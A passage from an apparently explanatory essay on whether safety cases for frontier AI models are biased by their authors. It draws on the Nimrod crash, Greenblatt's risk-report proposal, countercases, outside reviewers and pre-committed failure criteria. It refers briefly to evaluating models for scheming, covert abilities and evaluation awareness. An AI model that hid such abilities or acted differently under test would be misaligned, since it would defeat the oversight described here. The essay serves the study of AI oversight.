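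| Anthropic | Pilot sabotage risk report, 2025 | Empirical evidence about behaviour and abilities; conceptual analysis of routes to harm; evidence about the setting | Evidence that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use | Formal proof |
| Anthropic | Risk Report, August 2026 | Empirical and conceptual evidence about covert abilities | Measurement of evaluation awareness | Formal proof |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Empirical and negative evidence about safeguards; threat modelling; likelihood of misuse | Standard for an adequate case | Mathematical evidence |
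| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro report, 2025 | Capability tests; conceptual argument about scheming | Evidence about the setting; criteria for acceptable risk | Formal proof |

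## Does arguing for safety bias the evidence?

A company that writes a safety case for its own model knows which conclusion it needs. Critics object that the company will look for favourable evidence, interpret unclear results generously, and stop searching once the case seems strong enough. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. It can occur even if the company is honest and every result in the safety case is true.

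Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests. A safe model has a 90% chance of doing well on each, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance. The safety case reports three good results. A reader who thinks these were the only tests will calculate that a safe model was 91 times as likely to produce them. But an unsafe model would do well on at least three of ten tests about a third of the time. If the author picked the best three, a safe model was only about three times as likely to provide three good results. A reader who was 50% confident that the model is safe should then become 76% confident, rather than the 99% implied by the first calculation.

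Bias can also enter through small judgements. In the running example, the 10% doubt about the company's conduct is based on two earlier lapses, one of which was the long holiday when nobody read the alerts. An author who thought the holiday too minor to count would have halved this doubt, raising total confidence from 77.9% to 82.2%.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression, which the crew could not reach. Eighteen months earlier, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for these aircraft.

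In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

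The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft were getting older and that the air force had used them more heavily since the late 1990s. The aircraft had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone.

The Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrods' base knew it existed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the task as using old documents to show that the aircraft was safe, rather than looking for gaps.

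MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes further, saying the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash. Haddon-Cave himself draws a narrower conclusion. He lists the outsourced safety case as one of seven steps that led to the loss, beginning with poor design in the 1960s, and he calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He complains that military safety cases were written to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of to examine why a hazard might make it unsafe.

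### Does the format cause the bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of the safety case as a format. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. According to the safety researcher Andrew Rae in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson is concerned that a regulator who reads such an argument may adopt its writers' mindset, when the regulator's job is to challenge them.

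Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from the same bias. In another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, someone who works closely with about six to twelve assessors saw no difference between how they approach safety cases and how assessors work in civil aerospace. The writer also knew of companies that present the same arguments about the same equipment in both systems.

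These are informal observations, and the assessors would find it hard to notice a bias they all share. But Ladkin's question is a good one, because replacing safety cases with another kind of document would not stop a manufacturer from selecting the evidence it supplies for its own product.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Even if that is true, the bias might be too small to change most decisions.

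Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, help identify when the problem is serious. They call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They note that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. When that assumption is wrong, the activity has the same weakness as a red team that could not have found a flaw.

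Rae and Alexander studied four major accidents, chosen because accounts of them gave beliefs about safety an important role, so their study can show that the problem occurs but not how common it is. They point out that NASA put substantial effort into identifying and managing safety issues before the Challenger disaster, but was very reluctant to believe there were real problems. More safety work would not have helped unless people were prepared to change their minds.

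### Do safety cases make other industries safer?

The evidence that safety cases work is weak, even according to researchers who develop them. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York found little serious research on whether the effort that goes into a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews. Reports on large projects that used safety cases successfully are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

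Better studies are hard to do. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no company will develop the same system twice to compare two methods. Accidents are also rare. If a type of system had one accident per 100 years of operation and safety cases halved that rate (both numbers are invented), a study would need about 4,700 years of operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 940 systems per group running for five years.

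Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore suggest looking at intermediate effects too. Their example compares three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety argument, a detailed list of hazards, and the records required by an aviation standard. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better. They would then count safety events involving the software over five years.

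One hypothesis in the example is that a clearer argument makes little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software but reduces safety events when software steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, safety cases may help most with unfamiliar systems, such as frontier AI. But nobody has tested this hypothesis, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that too much formality could hide uncertainty from the people who need to see it.

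The lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases are useless. Most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too, so a regulator who rejected safety cases for this reason would have trouble justifying the alternative. But without such evidence, a long history of use in aviation or nuclear power is a poor reason to trust an AI company's safety case. The research on frontier AI has also had little scrutiny. Feakins and colleagues list the main documents and say that none of the work had gone through formal peer review.

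### Greenblatt's objection

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt applies the criticism to AI companies. He thinks that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, which is bad for their reasoning. He expects the effect to be worse at an AI company because the company probably wouldn't stop if it couldn't make a good case, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible.

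He would prefer companies to publish a risk report, which collects the strongest evidence for and against danger. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out, but it would not have to state how high the risk is. A company could still play down its problems, but its task would no longer be to defend the model.

Greenblatt also considers a strong counterargument, that a risk report could weaken the developer's burden of proof. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. This missing evidence counts against going ahead if the developer has to prove safety, but it lets the company continue if critics have to prove danger.

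Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry this burden. But he expects that emphasizing safety cases would produce bad ones, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to trigger strong action. He would still include a safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

The disagreement is largely about what companies and governments will do when a safety case fails. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against Greenblatt's pessimism, since bad test results stopped a release. But the company also had commercial reasons to cancel, and a clearly bad result is different from a safety case that merely lacks good evidence.

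Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is making the same criticism they do, because safety engineers already expect a safety case to combine evidence about risks throughout development. This addresses his complaint about what the document contains but not his complaint about incentives, since a company under pressure to launch could also be selective about what it includes in a document that covers all of development.

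### Evidence that comes too late

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers look for evidence too late, and this timing also matters for bias. Engineers in other industries develop a safety case from the start of a design until the system is retired. A developer who starts with a finished model has much more to lose from a bad result. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who warned of the "apologetic safety case", whose writers avoid uncomfortable truths about a system already in production because facing them might mean an expensive redesign.

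In their example, Feakins and colleagues divide the argument about each hazard into development, deployment and what happens afterwards. For knowledge about weapons, the developer would start with the text the model learns from. Since nobody can remove everything dangerous from that text, the developer would then train the model to refuse, add further protections because that training is imperfect, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues would also have managers consider some risks before development begins, such as those of a design whose reasoning people can't easily read, because the choice of design is hard to reverse by the time testers receive the finished model.

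Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues would probably reply that they limited their scope on purpose. Clymer and colleagues said they focused on deployment decisions and that their framework could also apply to decisions about continuing training. Buhl and colleagues restricted their paper to frontier AI partly because it presents "unique assurance challenges that warrant novel analysis". Later sketches cover more. The debate sketch is mainly about training, and the misuse safety case continues after release.

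This is a fair defence of the papers, but a less convincing one of a company that uses one of these sketches as its whole safety process. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate case for each stage, such as a "pretraining safety case", because early decisions affect what later safeguards have to do.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismissed as false the old criticism that companies only produce safety cases at the end of development. For much of the work on frontier AI, however, it has been close to true. Starting earlier would not remove the bias, though, because a company with three years of records has more favourable results to choose from than one with three weeks of tests.

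### Countercases

A countercase is a structured argument that the system is not safe. Its author succeeds by finding problems, so writing one can correct a one-sided search for evidence. Someone asked to argue that the Nimrod would catch fire might have started from the history of leaks and the position of the hot pipes rather than from 30 years of successful flights, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

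Clymer and colleagues briefly recommend reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the British Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases.

The objection conflates two proposals. Haddon-Cave proposed that the ministry keep the safety case but rename it a "Risk Case", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The regulator and the armed services would write a single, concise Risk Case for each type of aircraft. In a December 2009 statement, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. However, the ministry's 2024 guidance still uses the name "safety case".

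The British experience is weak evidence against countercases because it involved rejecting a replacement for the safety case, whereas a countercase is a second document written to challenge the safety case. But supporters have not shown that countercases work.

A poor countercase could make the safety case look better tested than it is. Whoever writes a countercase needs time, skill and access to the evidence, as a red team does. The written dissent in OpenAI's training guidelines comes close to a countercase, and its value depends on the same conditions.

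### Separate authors and reviewers

A reviewer who gains nothing from the launch can correct for the author's personal stake in the conclusion. But having separate organisations was not enough with the Nimrod. The ministry and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, could have challenged BAE Systems' work, yet the review found that neither had asked intelligent questions. Human Factors 101 recounts that the ministry had also "outsourced its thinking".

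Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services and their regulator to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. This suggests that at an AI company, the engineers who run the filters and read the alerts should help write the safety case, and someone outside the team should review it. Handing the writing to consultants could make the document more independent but less accurate.

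Reviewers also have to examine the argument itself. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". They checked whether a company was following its safety case but seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Kelly also noted that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one.

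Reviewers can reduce the influence that Leveson worries about by listing the hazards before they read the developer's argument. An independent list helped the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case. However, a reviewer who sees only the evidence the author selected may still miss the problem. In the example with ten tests, the reviewer could check all three reported results thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

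### Outside access to the records

A reviewer with access to the original records would also find the other seven results. Greenblatt suggests that a named outside team should ideally write the risk report. The team would work inside the company with the same access as employees, but outside its management structure. Other independent groups would review the report and say publicly whether the company had removed important evidence. To limit conflicts of interest, their members might have to agree not to take money from any AI company for five years.

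Readers without such access have a harder time finding what a report omits. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first risk report, notes that the 104-page document leaves out some risks and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered". An outsider can notice a missing topic by comparing the report with other companies' documents, but a missing test result is much harder to spot because the public report doesn't have to mention it.

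Giving outsiders access to a company's evidence corrects for selective reporting, but it can't supply results from awkward tests that the company never ran. Greenblatt warns that employees might share less information internally if they expected an embedded outsider to report it. He is also unsure whether outsiders are much better than staff at companies with relatively strong safety teams. One advantage of outsiders is that the public can more easily criticise a company for refusing a particular reviewer than for its choice of people for an internal team.

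### Deciding in advance what would defeat the case

A developer can also state, before seeing any results, which tests it will run and which results would make it abandon the case. If the developer had announced all ten tests, even a reader without access to the records would notice that seven were missing. In the running example, the developer could have decided in advance that any period of more than 24 hours in which nobody read the alerts would count as a failure. The long holiday would then have counted as a failure even if it seemed unimportant afterwards.

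This remedy deals with changes to the criteria, but an author who wants to pass can choose easy criteria at the start, so a reviewer should approve them before testing begins. The criteria can also miss a problem nobody expected, so a reviewer should still be able to raise a new objection after they are met.

Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case has to change as people learn more about the system. A developer can allow for such changes and still commit to criteria in advance by fixing them for one decision, revising them before the next, and recording the reasons. If the developer waives a criterion after seeing the result, an outside reviewer who has the original criteria can report the change.
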